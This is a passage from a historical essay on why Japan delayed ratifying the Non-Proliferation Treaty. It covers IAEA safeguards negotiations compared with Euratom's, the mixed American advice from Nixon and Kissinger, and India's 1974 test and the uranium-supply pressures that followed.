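|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year (50 man-days) |
| Other plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √*E* man-days, with the maximum never set below 1.5 man-years (450 man-days) |
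| Any other plant, such as a factory making ordinary reactor fuel | One third of a man-year plus 0.4 × *E* man-days |

A reprocessing plant might separate 900 kilograms of plutonium a year and never store more than that. If we leave aside its uranium, *E* is 900 and the maximum is 30 × √900, or 900 man-days a year. Keeping one inspector there around the clock would use three man-days every day, so the allowance would last 300 days.

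If the plant quadrupled its output to 3,600 kilograms, the square root would rise to 60 and the maximum inspection time to 1,800 man-days. Inspectors would have twice as much time to check four times as much plutonium. This favoured the owners of large plants but made the inspectors' task harder. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a 1 per cent accounting error would amount to 9 kilograms at the original output and 36 at the higher one.

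The minimum raises the cap for small plants. For the roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium the Tokai reactor produced each year, the formula gives 300 man-days, but a plant separating only that amount would still have a cap of 450.

The same inspection caps applied to Europe and Japan, so Europe would have an advantage only if its actual inspections fell further below them. In deciding how much to inspect, the IAEA had to consider under paragraph 81 how effective the national or regional system was, including whether it was independent of the companies that ran the plants. Euratom could point to years of experience, while Japan still had to organise a comparable system.

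### Preliminary talks, and a deadline to avoid

The Euratom countries needed their Council of Ministers to authorise formal talks with the IAEA, which it did on 20 December 1971, according to a note in *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973). France, a nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, had first asked for an exemption from Euratom's inspections because it feared that the agreement would bring its civilian plants under IAEA influence. The parties signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, called the agreement the most important yet for implementing the treaty's safeguards.

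Japan had started its own talks in 1972, but the treaty limited safeguards negotiations to eighteen months. If the talks had counted as formal negotiations, that period would have ended by mid-1974, before the government was ready to ratify. The rule did not yet bind a state that had not ratified, but the Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid a dispute about when the period had begun. With the IAEA's approval, it called the talks "preliminary" and agreed that they did not count as negotiations under Article III. It could then find out what terms Japan would get without committing to a date.

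The main result of the talks came in November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed, when the IAEA agreed in principle to apply the same inspection methods and workload to Japan as to Euratom, according to the ministry's January 1975 paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In return, Japan had to bring its domestic inspection system up to Euratom's technical standard. The IAEA's concession was the one Japan had demanded when it signed the treaty, and Japan could check it against a published European text.

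In January 1975, fourteen months later, the ministry was still preparing to resume the preliminary talks. The delay suggests that winning equal inspections was not the main obstacle to ratification, although part of it may have come from organising a national system. The ministry also stated that even a satisfactory safeguards text would not settle ratification, which would need a broader political decision covering disarmament and security. Equal treatment was therefore a condition for joining, but the promise of it was not enough to persuade Japan.

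In February 1975, according to JAEA, negotiators agreed to streamline the IAEA's inspections and make the fullest possible use of Japan's own accounting system. This agreement allowed the government to tell the Diet that Japan could expect equality with the Euratom countries.

### The warnings that Imai reported

According to Takeda's summary, Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the Foreign Ministry, reported two warnings from the talks. Fischer, who led the IAEA's negotiators, said that Japan would face substantial consequences if it failed to ratify after receiving such significant concessions. Dwight Porter, the US ambassador to the IAEA, predicted harsh criticism in Congress if Japan postponed ratification. He also said that the agency was making a special effort to restrain logical objections from its own Department of Safeguards.

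Porter's remark suggests that equal treatment was a real concession. Takeda does not describe the department's objections, but a plausible one is that Euratom's inspectors worked for a multinational organisation that no single state controlled, while Japan's would work for the government whose nuclear industry they were checking. If the IAEA relied on Japan's inspectors to the same extent, other governments could ask for the same arrangement, much as Cole had feared in the 1950s.

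The date of Imai's report affects its meaning. Takeda places it in February 1974, when the negotiations were "nearly concluded". That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's January 1975 paper, in which the talks had produced only an agreement in principle and had yet to resume. February 1975 fits much better, because JAEA dates the agreement on inspections to that month. Takeda also numbers Imai's report immediately after the January 1975 paper, although his numbering does not always follow dates. It is easy to get a year wrong, as the ministry's paper does when it dates the Euratom agreement correctly to April 1973 in one place but to April 1974 in another.

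The year was therefore probably 1975, though only the original document could settle it. By February 1975, Prime Minister Takeo Miki had announced that he intended to ratify, and LDP deliberations had begun on 31 January, according to the chronology in the published notebooks of Takanori Kazuhara, who headed the ministry's disarmament office. If the report dates from 1975, the warnings could not have caused Miki's decision, although they gave officials another reason to carry it through. If it dates from 1974, it would be evidence of American pressure before the government had moved, which would strengthen the dependence explanation. In either case, Porter was predicting criticism, and Takeda's summary does not mention a threat to cut off fuel. Fischer's "substantial consequences" could have meant several things, including less generous inspection terms.

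### Was the treatment equal?

Japan ratified in June 1976 without a signed safeguards agreement. It signed one in Vienna on 4 March 1977, and the agreement entered into force on 2 December, six days before the eighteen-month deadline, counting from the day of ratification. According to the IAEA, the European agreement did not enter into force until 21 February 1977, so when the Diet voted, no one in Japan could yet see how it worked in practice.

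The main parts of the Japanese and European agreements are nearly identical. Both require the IAEA to avoid duplicating work, disrupting plants and hampering economic development. They contain the same rules on commercial secrets, routine access to strategic points and maximum inspection time. Japan's agreement also met other demands Japan had made in its 1970 statement. Article 23 suspended IAEA safeguards under older agreements, and Article 15 made the agency pay for any additional measurements its inspectors requested.

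The important differences are in the protocols attached to the two agreements, which describe how inspectors work together. Both require the IAEA to inspect at the same time as the European or Japanese inspectors, and to rely on observing those inspectors' work whenever that is enough. IAEA inspectors can do more if they find it essential and urgent. Both protocols also make the agreed estimates of inspection time the maximum under normal conditions, which can be lower than the cap in paragraph 80. The table lists the terms that differ, based on the IAEA texts of the two protocols and the main agreements.

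| Subject | Euratom, 1973 | Japan, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of equal treatment | None in the protocol | Treatment no less favourable than other states or groups receive, if Japan's system is equally independent and effective |
| Condition for keeping to the agreed inspection time | Euratom carries out its own inspections | Japan carries out its own inspections and achieves its technical objective at the plant |
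| Attendance and sampling | The two sides agree in advance when IAEA inspectors attend and how they choose samples | The protocol has no equivalent articles |
| Additional checks on stocktaking | A joint committee must discuss and agree them first | The protocol has no equivalent article |
| Shipments to France or Britain | Exempt from IAEA checks before dispatch, as transfers within Euratom | The IAEA can check them before dispatch |

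Japan obtained a guarantee that Euratom did not have. It also covered any later improvements in the treatment the IAEA gave others, which mattered because the European arrangements kept changing. The European Commission (1979) reported that the original "rules and methods" no longer worked after Euratom and the IAEA adopted new solutions such as joint teams.

But the guarantee depended on the quality of Japan's own system, and Japan had to show results, whereas Euratom only had to carry out its inspections. The exemption for shipments also favoured the Europeans. A West German company could send spent fuel to a French reprocessing plant without an IAEA check before dispatch, but the IAEA could inspect a Japanese company's shipment to the same plant. The separate arrangements for individual plants may have covered some of the missing details on sampling and attendance.

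Japan's terms were therefore substantially equal to Euratom's on the points that had worried Japanese industry most: the duration of inspections, access and trade secrets. They were not identical, and Japan could lose the benefit if its inspectorate fell short. Japan had won its terms partly by promising to build an inspection system, while Euratom already ran one when it won comparable terms.

### What Japan had to build

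The agreement required Japan to establish a state system to account for and control all its nuclear material under safeguards, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a Japanese organisation. The government had to make sure that plants could measure what they received, produced, shipped and lost, and it had to evaluate any discrepancies. It collected operators' reports, kept central accounts and sent the IAEA monthly reports of changes in stocks.

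Japan needed more than accounting to earn Euratom's terms. Article 3 also required it to verify the material independently, so it had to have its own inspectors and could not rely on company figures alone. The inspectors had to plan inspections with the IAEA and tell it in advance what they would check. After each inspection, the government had to give the IAEA the inspectors' working papers if IAEA staff had attended, or a report if they had not. The agreement's preamble also describes a system of sanctions.

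Independence was the hardest standard to demonstrate, because the inspectors would answer to a government that was promoting nuclear power. Some politicians doubted that Japan could do the inspections at all. According to Takeda, upper-house member Keikichi Masuhara was still asking in March 1976 whether Japanese authorities could inspect domestic plants alongside the IAEA.

### The American and British offers

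Equal terms with Euratom did not resolve Japan's original complaint that the nuclear powers escaped inspection. The United States and Britain had tried to address this complaint in December 1967 by offering to open their civilian plants to the IAEA. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* traces the American agreement to the objections that Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members raised that year.

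These offers were meant to reduce the commercial disadvantage, since an American reactor or fuel company might have to accept inspectors just as its Japanese competitors did. They excluded activities directly related to national security, so they did not limit the two countries' weapons.

The American offer to accept inspections also depended on Japan and West Germany, the major non-nuclear states. According to the ministry's January 1975 paper, the United States took the offer to the IAEA in November 1972 on the premise that both would undergo equivalent inspections under the NPT. Japan therefore had to decide whether to join before it could see American plants under inspection. When the paper was written, the United States was still negotiating with the IAEA, and Britain had begun its own talks.

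The Japanese government praised both countries for offering to accept safeguards and urged the other nuclear powers to do the same in its June 1976 statement on ratifying the treaty, which JAEA reproduces. The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA on 18 November 1977, but the agreement did not enter into force until 9 December 1980, four and a half years after Japan ratified.

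## 1969 to 1974: Washington's contradictory advice on ratifying

While Japanese negotiators worked on inspections, American officials gave Tokyo conflicting advice on whether to ratify. The State Department told Japanese diplomats that it wanted Japan in the treaty, but President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Sato in private that Japan need not hurry.

### Nixon rules out arm-twisting

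On 29 January 1969, nine days into Nixon's presidency, his National Security Council met to discuss American ratification. Kissinger asked how hard the United States should push other countries afterwards. According to minutes quoted in *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), Nixon replied that there was to be no "arm twisting" and that each country could decide for itself. Kissinger repeated the phrase in a list of agreed actions, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1969), which Nixon initialled.

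On 5 February 1969 Nixon asked the Senate to approve the treaty, writing in his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969) that he had always supported halting the spread of nuclear weapons. The same day, in the secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (1969), or NSDM 6, Kissinger told the heads of the departments concerned that American officials were to sound optimistic that other countries would join, but not pressure them or take part in any plan to do so.

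NSDM 6 singles out West Germany and does not mention Japan. Nixon had not given up on persuasion, either. In *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969), also dated 5 February, Kissinger commissioned a study of where key countries stood and how the United States could influence their decisions to sign or ratify. Shimoda, the Japanese ambassador, correctly judged that summer that the new administration was less interested in the treaty than Johnson's had been. But Nixon's orders in 1969 only ruled out pressure, and did not encourage any country to stay out of the treaty.

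### Sato's question at San Clemente

Sato met Nixon at the president's home in San Clemente, California, on 6 and 7 January 1972, shortly before Nixon's visit to China. Nixon's announcement of that trip in July 1971 had shocked Tokyo, which reportedly had thirty minutes' warning (Ryoya Ishimoto, *Henry Kissinger and Japan*, 2024). U. Alexis Johnson, then acting secretary of state, advised Nixon that the meeting would succeed if Sato left confident that the United States would protect Japan's concerns in dealing with Beijing (*Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Johnson to President Nixon*).

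On the second morning only Kissinger, the Japanese ambassador Nobuhiko Ushiba and two interpreters joined the two leaders. They discussed China and the arms talks with Moscow, and then Sato asked whether Japan should move rapidly to ratify the NPT. James Wickel, the American interpreter, wrote up the conversation, mostly in reported speech, in his *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972), which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published.

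Nixon began by repeating his 1969 position that each nation should decide in the light of its own interests and that the United States was not pressing Japan. He added that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", then immediately asked Sato to forget the remark.

Sato asked Ushiba whether inspection was the only thing holding up ratification, and Ushiba said it was. O'Mahoney attributes this claim to Sato, but in Wickel's account Sato only asked the question. Ushiba's answer was incomplete. Inspection was an obstacle, since Euratom had not yet settled its own terms with the IAEA, but the LDP had also agreed to the signing only on condition of a careful review.

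Nixon agreed that inspection was very important, then went back to the subject he had just asked Sato to forget. He said Japan's position in Asia would be stronger if its possible opponents had cause to worry. He understood that the government had to tell its public that Japan would not develop its military power, but in foreign policy he thought it was better to leave the neighbours somewhat concerned and not to specify what Japan would not do. He cited President Eisenhower's view that it was a mistake to tell an enemy what you would do, and a worse one to tell him what you would not do.

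Sato did not take up the suggestion. He answered that anti-war feeling in Japan was deep-rooted and would take more time to change. Younger people were beginning to want to defend the country themselves, he said, but all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons. He described his visit to the Hiroshima museum the previous August and asked the United States to return any remaining material on the bombing. Nixon said he would look into it, then recalled a hunting story in which a sitting duck could easily become a Peking duck.

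### Why China mattered

Neither leader named the potential enemy, and the joke is the only hint of China in the exchange about the treaty. Nixon may have meant either China or the Soviet Union, since Sato had earlier described both as major Communist neighbours. But the two men had spent much of the morning discussing China, and Nixon had told Sato that Beijing respected a strong, competitive adversary. O'Mahoney concludes that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

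Ratification would have reduced that uncertainty by making a treaty obligation out of a policy that any cabinet could drop. Japan could still have built a bomb, but China would have had less reason to fear a sudden one.

Doubt about Japan was also useful in Washington's diplomacy. Ishimoto describes how Kissinger raised the threat of a stronger Japan with Chinese premier Zhou Enlai during his secret visit in July 1971. Kissinger had already told the Soviet ambassador that January that he was concerned about the rise of both Japan and China. Ishimoto calls Japan a "pawn" in these talks. The tactic presumably worked best if Japan looked capable of arming itself and the American alliance seemed to be stopping it. His examples concern Japanese power in general, so they make the China motive plausible but don't show that the treaty was part of the plan.

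### Kissinger's private messages

Kissinger approved Wickel's account but allowed no further distribution. Secretary of State William Rogers joined the leaders only for their next meeting, at eleven o'clock. Kissinger let him see the record of that meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's second *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972). The State Department therefore probably kept advising Japan without knowing what Nixon had said.

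In April 1972 it warned Kissinger that Nixon's latest annual report on foreign policy had left out the NPT, and that people in Tokyo now believed the administration was becoming less committed to the treaty, particularly where Japan was concerned. A White House aide responded by adding a general statement to Nixon's draft remarks for the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention.

U. Alexis Johnson, by now back as under secretary, tried again before Kissinger flew to Tokyo in June. In his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, he asked Kissinger to confirm that the United States still wanted Japan to ratify. He wrote that the Japanese government and public kept showing uncertainty about how firmly Washington opposed a Japanese bomb, and that a Soviet official at the IAEA had raised the matter too. The State Department had already reassured both Tokyo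 and Moscow, but Johnson wanted someone more senior to end the doubts. He also expected Beijing to greatly welcome Japanese membership, which he saw as a reason to press ahead, whereas Nixon had told Sato that Japan would be better served by worrying its neighbours.

Kissinger ignored the request. On 13 June, in a conversation that O'Mahoney quotes, he complained to Nixon that the State Department had been "bugging the daylights out of me" to support the treaty publicly and pressure the Japanese. Nixon said he hoped Kissinger had not done it. Kissinger replied that he had mumbled whenever the American ambassador was present, but had told Sato and Foreign Minister Takeo Fukuda privately that "what you said in San Clemente is our policy". The ambassador, Robert Ingersoll, later reported that some Japanese bureaucrats were annoyed at how hard it was to keep track of Kissinger's statements, according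 to the Office of the Historian's notes on its documents for *November 1971–December 1972*.

Kakuei Tanaka replaced Sato as prime minister that July, but Kissinger raised the treaty with Sato again in Tokyo in February 1973. When Kissinger asked whether he recalled their earlier discussion, Sato said he recalled it in detail and often thought of it. Kissinger assured him that the policy had not changed and advised him to ignore what anyone else might say.

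### Policy or passing remark

O'Mahoney sees a consistent policy of dissuading Japan from ratifying, and argues that the San Clemente exchange can only mean that Nixon wanted China to think Japan might build a bomb. The exchange alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because Nixon might have been thinking aloud. He gave the official line first and immediately took back his remark about delay. Much of the rest was a general maxim about deterrence that he also used in other settings. In a record held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, one speaker, evidently Nixon, again tells Sato that saying "we won't do this or that encourages aggression". That talk, which seems to have concerned the Vietnam War, probably took place on 31 January 1973, when the Richard Nixon Foundation's log of *Tape 845, Conversation 6 (845-006b)* records the two men meeting in the Oval Office.

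Nixon may have improvised his remark in January, but by June 1972 at the latest the White House was deliberately discouraging ratification. That month Kissinger presented Nixon's words to two Japanese leaders as American policy and told Nixon that he had done so. Eight months later he repeated the message to Sato.

Kissinger may only have been confirming that the United States would not press Japan, as Nixon had at San Clemente. His advice to ignore other Americans suggests more, because the State Department was the part of the government telling Tokyo to ratify. But none of these records shows Nixon or Kissinger telling Japan to build a bomb or to reject the treaty for good. They encouraged Sato to leave the matter open, which was also what the Japanese advocates of a free hand wanted.

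### The summer of 1973

Tanaka encountered the contradiction when he visited Washington. According to declassified Japanese papers reported by The Japan Times, American negotiators proposed that the joint statement record a promise from Tanaka to the president that Japan would contribute to disarmament by ratifying the NPT.

The Japanese refused. They said that LDP members were divided and that such a clause would make the government appear to have given in to American pressure, which would make early ratification harder. The Americans eventually dropped the clause, and the statement of 1 August did not include it. In public the government still cited disarmament as its reason to wait, but in private it also worried about upsetting LDP members who wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons.

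Nixon took a different tone on 31 July, the day before the statement came out. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the conversation, in which he remarked that Japan could have had a nuclear capability but did not, and that many other national leaders in fact considered it a nuclear power. He added that an economic giant could not remain a "political pygmy", and asked what role Tanaka saw for Japan in the world. Tanaka said twice that Japan would not have nuclear weapons because of its constitution. He also promised to support US-centred international cooperation on energy, including uranium enrichment.

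Nixon did not mention the NPT in this passage, so it is weaker evidence of discouragement than Kissinger's messages to Sato. He may have been flattering Tanaka into accepting a larger international role. But Tanaka had just turned down a ratification clause, and nothing Nixon said here suggested that he minded.

### How opponents in Tokyo used it

In March 1974 the diplomat Toshio Yamazaki told American officials that opponents of the treaty in the Japanese cabinet were claiming the United States was no longer really enthusiastic about it. Two months later, India's first nuclear test gave opponents new arguments.

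Masahiro Nishibori, Japan's disarmament ambassador, was more explicit on 5 September, when he spoke to Owen Zurhellen, a senior State Department official for East Asia. Nishibori mentioned reports that Nixon had told Sato quite directly that Japan would do better not to ratify and to keep its option to go nuclear. Washington had never explicitly denied these reports. He said the few LDP politicians who opposed the treaty were relying largely on the claim that the United States did not want Japan to ratify.

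The story had become blunter in the retelling. Wickel recorded that Nixon suggested delay, then at once asked Sato to forget the suggestion. O'Mahoney thinks word of the White House's attitude probably spread quickly among top Japanese policymakers, but he does not trace how. On the Japanese side, at least Sato, Ushiba, their interpreter and Fukuda had heard some version directly. Other doubts arose independently, from sources such as the omission in Nixon's annual report.

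The claim that the Americans preferred Japan to wait was awkward for the treaty's supporters because they also appealed to the alliance. If it was true, an opponent could block the treaty and still present himself as a good ally.

Nishibori suggested that Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, use his November visit to Tokyo to tell Tanaka that he hoped Japan would ratify. Even a low-key statement, Nishibori said, would be "crucial" and would persuade the prime minister to proceed. Nishibori wanted the treaty ratified and was asking the Americans for help, so he had reason to exaggerate Ford's influence. Opponents also had objections that did not depend on Nixon, including the treaty's inequality. But Yamazaki had described the same argument about Nixon six months earlier.

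Kissinger changed his advice after the Indian test, but in February 1975 American officials were still reporting a growing feeling in Tokyo that the United States no longer cared whether Japan ratified. They complained to Kissinger that Yasuhiro Nakasone, Tanaka's former trade and industry minister, was misrepresenting Kissinger's past comments to support this view. Given what Kissinger had told Sato, Nakasone's account was more accurate than the officials acknowledged.

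Sato urged Japan to ratify the treaty in his Nobel Peace Prize address of 11 December 1974, according to *Sato's Nobel Speech* by Peter Rodman, an aide to Kissinger. Since Kissinger had changed his position by then and had discussed the speech with Sato in November, the address is a poor guide to what Sato thought in 1972.

### Was Japan pushed in from the start?

These documents show that Washington did not push Japan towards ratification throughout the period. O'Mahoney points out that the declassified records contradict the political scientist Joseph Frankel's 1977 claim that American attitudes had consistently favoured it. In June 1974 Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, told colleagues that the United States had once taken the lead in promoting the treaty but had since relaxed in a way he did not like.

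The dependence explanation does not require constant American pressure, however, because it also predicts that Japan would stall when Washington seemed not to care, which is what happened. Sato asked Nixon what Japan should do, opponents of the treaty cited American wishes as an argument against it, and Nishibori wanted an American president to speak in its favour. The one clear American request, the clause of 1973, failed partly because the Japanese government did not want to be seen obeying Washington.

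Until November 1973, the unfinished inspection terms were another reason for the delay. Washington's advice that Japan take its time did the treaty's supporters little harm while they were still waiting for the IAEA, but it mattered more in the long pause that followed. Yamazaki and Nishibori both spoke to the Americans then, and their accounts are the best evidence that Washington's apparent indifference helped delay ratification.

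## 1974 to 1976: India's test and the threat to Japan's fuel supply

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and described it as peaceful. The country had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. But India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for civilian use. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials who reviewed American policy after the test, called that reactor an early aberration, because nearly every other nuclear plant sold to a non-nuclear state came with safeguards.

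The test at first helped opponents of ratification in Tokyo. Over the following year it also led the United States and Canada to change their policies, which made uranium supply a much stronger argument for ratifying.

### The reaction in Tokyo

Within days of the explosion, Japanese defence and nuclear experts were predicting that it would make their country more reluctant to ratify, according to American cables that O'Mahoney cites. In June Tanaka said publicly that the government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify under current conditions and so renew its promise to forgo nuclear weapons. The US embassy reported on 28 June that the Foreign Ministry itself had begun to question the timing of ratification. Some in the ministry feared that if the mood continued, the chance to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would disappear, perhaps for good.

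Yoshiro Kawashima, who directed the Nuclear Material Control Center, told the Americans that two months earlier no Japanese politician or official would have openly called for keeping the nuclear option, but that such calls were now "commonplace" on the right of the LDP. He probably exaggerated, since the "free hand" had been part of the debate for years, and in 1973 the government was already worried about LDP members who wanted nuclear weapons. But those members now spoke more freely. India had shown that a country outside the treaty could test a device, and the American response had been mild, as the NSC Under Secretaries Committee admitted a month after the test.

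### Reactors for Egypt and Israel

The Nixon administration made matters worse in June, when it announced plans to sell power reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel. The talks had begun before the Indian test. Egypt had signed the NPT but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed.

The plans undercut the main argument of the treaty's Japanese supporters. That summer U. Alexis Johnson, the former ambassador to Tokyo, told Kissinger's staff he had heard from private sources that the supporters were warning that Japan might eventually lose the United States as a supplier of commercial fuel if it did not ratify. The warning was hard to believe while Washington was offering fuel to two non-members that had fought a war the previous October. Kinji Moriyama, the head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, immediately cited the offers as proof that Japan did not need the treaty to secure its fuel.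 In July the Foreign Ministry told the US embassy that the Indian test and the two offers had strengthened the treaty's opponents.

The terms were stricter than they seemed in Tokyo. According to the NSC Under Secretaries Committee, the proposed agreements went beyond the usual IAEA safeguards. The United States would not promise even to consider supplying highly enriched uranium, and it would have a say in where plutonium was stored and reprocessed. The buyers would have to confirm that they would not use American material in any explosive.

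After members of Congress attacked the deals, the administration went further and demanded safeguards on every nuclear plant in each country, including those the United States had not supplied. Israel then backed away. O'Mahoney suggests it may not have wanted inspectors at its Dimona reactor, which it used for its weapons programme. Nobody signed an agreement until 5 August 1976, two months after Japan ratified.

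By July 1975 the embassy in Tokyo judged that the recent tightening of American controls had largely settled Japanese doubts about the two offers. The episode was at first an argument against ratification, as evidence that non-members could get American reactors on easy terms, but within months it had in effect become an argument for ratification because it showed how quickly Washington could tighten those terms.

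### Washington reviews its policy

Five days after the Indian test, Kissinger (1974) ordered a review of American policy on the NPT on Nixon's behalf in *National Security Study Memorandum 202*. He asked officials whether the United States should press countries that had not signed the treaty to join, and if so how hard. Japan had signed but not ratified, so it did not fit that wording, but the officials included it in the review.

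The draft study of 21 June described Japan, Italy and West Germany as reasonably likely to join the treaty within a year, but also reported that early ratification in Japan had "suffered a setback". The committee thought that as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear weapons capability or conduct "peaceful" explosions if Washington responded weakly to India's test. It recommended telling the Japanese government that the United States had an "intense interest" in ratification that year, showing progress on the offer to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and consulting Tokyo about the delay in Italy.

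A large part of Japan's nuclear power industry depended on American fuel, and the committee counted this among the reasons Japan was unlikely to build a bomb. But it warned that American pressure could drive customers to suppliers with looser rules, or push them to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. It also expected American influence to shrink, because new enrichment plants were opening abroad while the existing American ones were running out of spare capacity.

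*Analytical Staff Meeting on Non-Proliferation Strategy* (Iklé and Lord, 1974) turned the review into a plan of action for Kissinger on 31 July. Fred Iklé headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Winston Lord ran the State Department's policy planning staff. Their paper, as O'Mahoney quotes it, singled out Italy and Japan as countries that might delay or decide against ratifying. Under the plan, American officials were to tell Japan that it would be in "a more favorable position" for international nuclear cooperation inside the treaty than outside it.

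Kissinger discussed the plan with his staff in early August. O'Mahoney dates the meeting to 8 August, but the State Department's *The Secretary's Analytical Staff Meeting on Non-Proliferation* (1974), which seems to record the same discussion, is dated 2 August. Kissinger was sceptical and asked Lord why he called the NPT "central". Lord answered that it was the United States' main worldwide instrument, that it supported export controls, and that it banned peaceful nuclear explosions. Iklé added that a government that had ratified the treaty would find it harder at home to decide to build a bomb.

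Kissinger also doubted that the United States could make anyone ratify. Iklé replied that Japan and Italy were close to a decision. The staff then discussed making nuclear supplies or technical cooperation "contingent on membership", which might persuade such countries to ratify. Someone also raised the idea of reserving enrichment and reprocessing plants for members, since no non-signatory had yet received one. After the discussion, Kissinger was willing to try a conference of nuclear suppliers, and he moved from discouraging Japanese ratification to supporting it unenthusiastically.

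The recommendations that reached President Ford were milder than "contingent on membership". In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee*, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll proposed high-level messages to remove any doubt in Tokyo that the United States wanted ratification. Ingersoll had been ambassador to Japan when Kissinger was privately telling Sato the opposite. He suggested telling the Japanese that ratification would help them play the largest possible role in international nuclear commerce.

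He also wanted the United States to develop visible ways of favouring NPT members, in fuel, reactors, technical support and possibly credit. In the same memorandum he asked for urgent work to define that preference, so American officials were preparing to promise Japan better treatment before their government had decided what it would include.

### What American officials told Japan

Ford visited Japan from 18 to 22 November 1974. Japan's disarmament ambassador, Nishibori, had wanted Ford to tell Tanaka, if only in a low-key way, that he hoped for ratification. In his briefing notes, Kissinger suggested that Ford say he was glad to note Japan's announced intention to ratify. Kissinger also advised against "heavy pressure".

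The leaders spent much of their first meeting on food, American beef, aid to South Vietnam and oil, according to the Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). Tanaka said that developing alternatives to oil, including nuclear power, was Japan's most serious concern. Kissinger said the United States was prepared to take Japan's needs into account, and mentioned the two countries' joint agreement on uranium enrichment. In this conversation, the Americans treated help with nuclear fuel as part of the friendship and attached no conditions to it.

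Kissinger was clearer in public, saying that the United States still favoured Japanese ratification and that the Japanese had not explained the delay, Stars and Stripes reported. A few days later, at Vladivostok, Ford proposed to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that they make a "major effort to get the laggards to sign", according to the Office of the Historian. This was close to what Nixon's 1969 directive had ruled out.

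Public support from Washington did not end the confusion in Tokyo. On 18 February 1975, Iklé warned Ford in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the treaty was at an impasse because Japan and Italy might delay indefinitely. He expected West Germany to stay out if Italy did, and thought other signatories might then refuse to ratify or even withdraw. He recommended telling the Japanese plainly that the United States wanted them in, to correct their "mistaken impression that we are rather indifferent". That impression was out of date, but it had fairly described Nixon and Kissinger's position until the previous summer.

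Six days later Ingersoll delivered a formal message to Takeshi Yasukawa, the Japanese ambassador. He said Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible, and that ratifying would "strengthen the weight of Japan's voice" in dealings with nuclear suppliers and in peaceful nuclear cooperation.

In March, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed with Iklé's proposals in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to Secretary of State Kissinger* (Schlesinger, 1975), but would have considered "somewhat more forceful means of persuasion" with both Japan and Italy. The next message that O'Mahoney describes, which Kissinger sent in September 1975, was more specific but not more forceful. In it, Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would "simplify a number of other matters", including American exports of certain nuclear materials and equipment.

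None of these messages was a threat, because none stated both a condition and a consequence, such as an end to deliveries if Japan had not ratified by a given date. The Americans told Japan what would become easier if it ratified, without saying what might become harder otherwise. Iklé came closest to a warning in early 1976, when he told visiting members of the Diet that Congress and the public would more readily support nuclear transactions with NPT members. But he was predicting how others might behave, as Ambassador Porter had when he spoke of criticism in Congress.

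The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs noted in its *Cablegram from Department of Foreign Affairs to Embassy in Tokyo* (9 October 1974) that the Americans had been "unforthcoming" with the Japanese. It speculated that the United States might have set conditions on nuclear cooperation that Australia did not know about. O'Mahoney, who worked through the American cables, mentions no such conditions. Neither do the Japanese ministry's papers of August 1974 and January 1975, although they were meant for officials who would have needed to know about them.

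### What the contract clause allowed

The United States did have one written power over Japan's fuel. The US Atomic Energy Commission enriched uranium for foreign power companies under contract. From 1971, the American government could terminate these contracts unilaterally if they conflicted with its NPT obligations, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's table of August 1974. A side letter confirmed that this applied to Japan. The ministry's January 1975 paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive instead describes a power to suspend supply, and describes the side letter as being with the Japanese customers.

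Both ministry papers point to the export rule in Article III as the obligation that could trigger the clause. That rule requires safeguards on the fuel but does not require the buyer to join the treaty. Japan's supply agreements already met the safeguards requirement, so the clause gave Washington no ground to stop deliveries in 1974, whether or not Japan ratified.

This could have changed if Japan's existing safeguards had lapsed, which neither government wanted, or if the United States had adopted a stricter view of its duties, under which it could not supply a country that kept any of its plants closed to inspectors. As the ministry describes it, the clause let the American government act alone, whereas ordinary contract disputes can go to a court or an arbitrator.

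Professor Nozawa therefore had a good legal case when he said that Japan need not worry about its fuel. The record also supported him, since the United States had kept supplying Japan after Japan signed the treaty in 1970 without ratifying it, and it supplied other non-members. Roberto Ducci, a senior Italian diplomat who wanted his country to stay out of the treaty, said in May 1974 that he knew of no American suggestion that delaying ratification would affect deliveries.

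Some statistical evidence also counts against O'Mahoney's argument. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that, on average, NPT membership made no difference to whether a country received civilian nuclear technology, or even made a cooperation agreement less likely. O'Mahoney answers that the countries most exposed to a refusal would have ratified to avoid it, so the refusals would not appear in the data. That could be true, but the same reasoning would explain away almost any lack of evidence. The argument needs cases in which a supplier demonstrably tied supply to ratification, and the American messages are weak evidence that this happened with Japan.

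Nozawa's argument was weaker about the future, because reactors need new fuel for decades and in 1974 the companies that would run Japan's reactors could see suppliers revising their rules. This helps explain why the nuclear industry and the Foreign Ministry both disagreed with him. They had reason to worry even if they did not expect Washington to invoke the clause soon, because Japan got most of its enriched uranium from the United States, and the contract let the United States stop supply for a stated reason and decide alone when that reason applied.

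### Canada's conditions for Italy and South Korea

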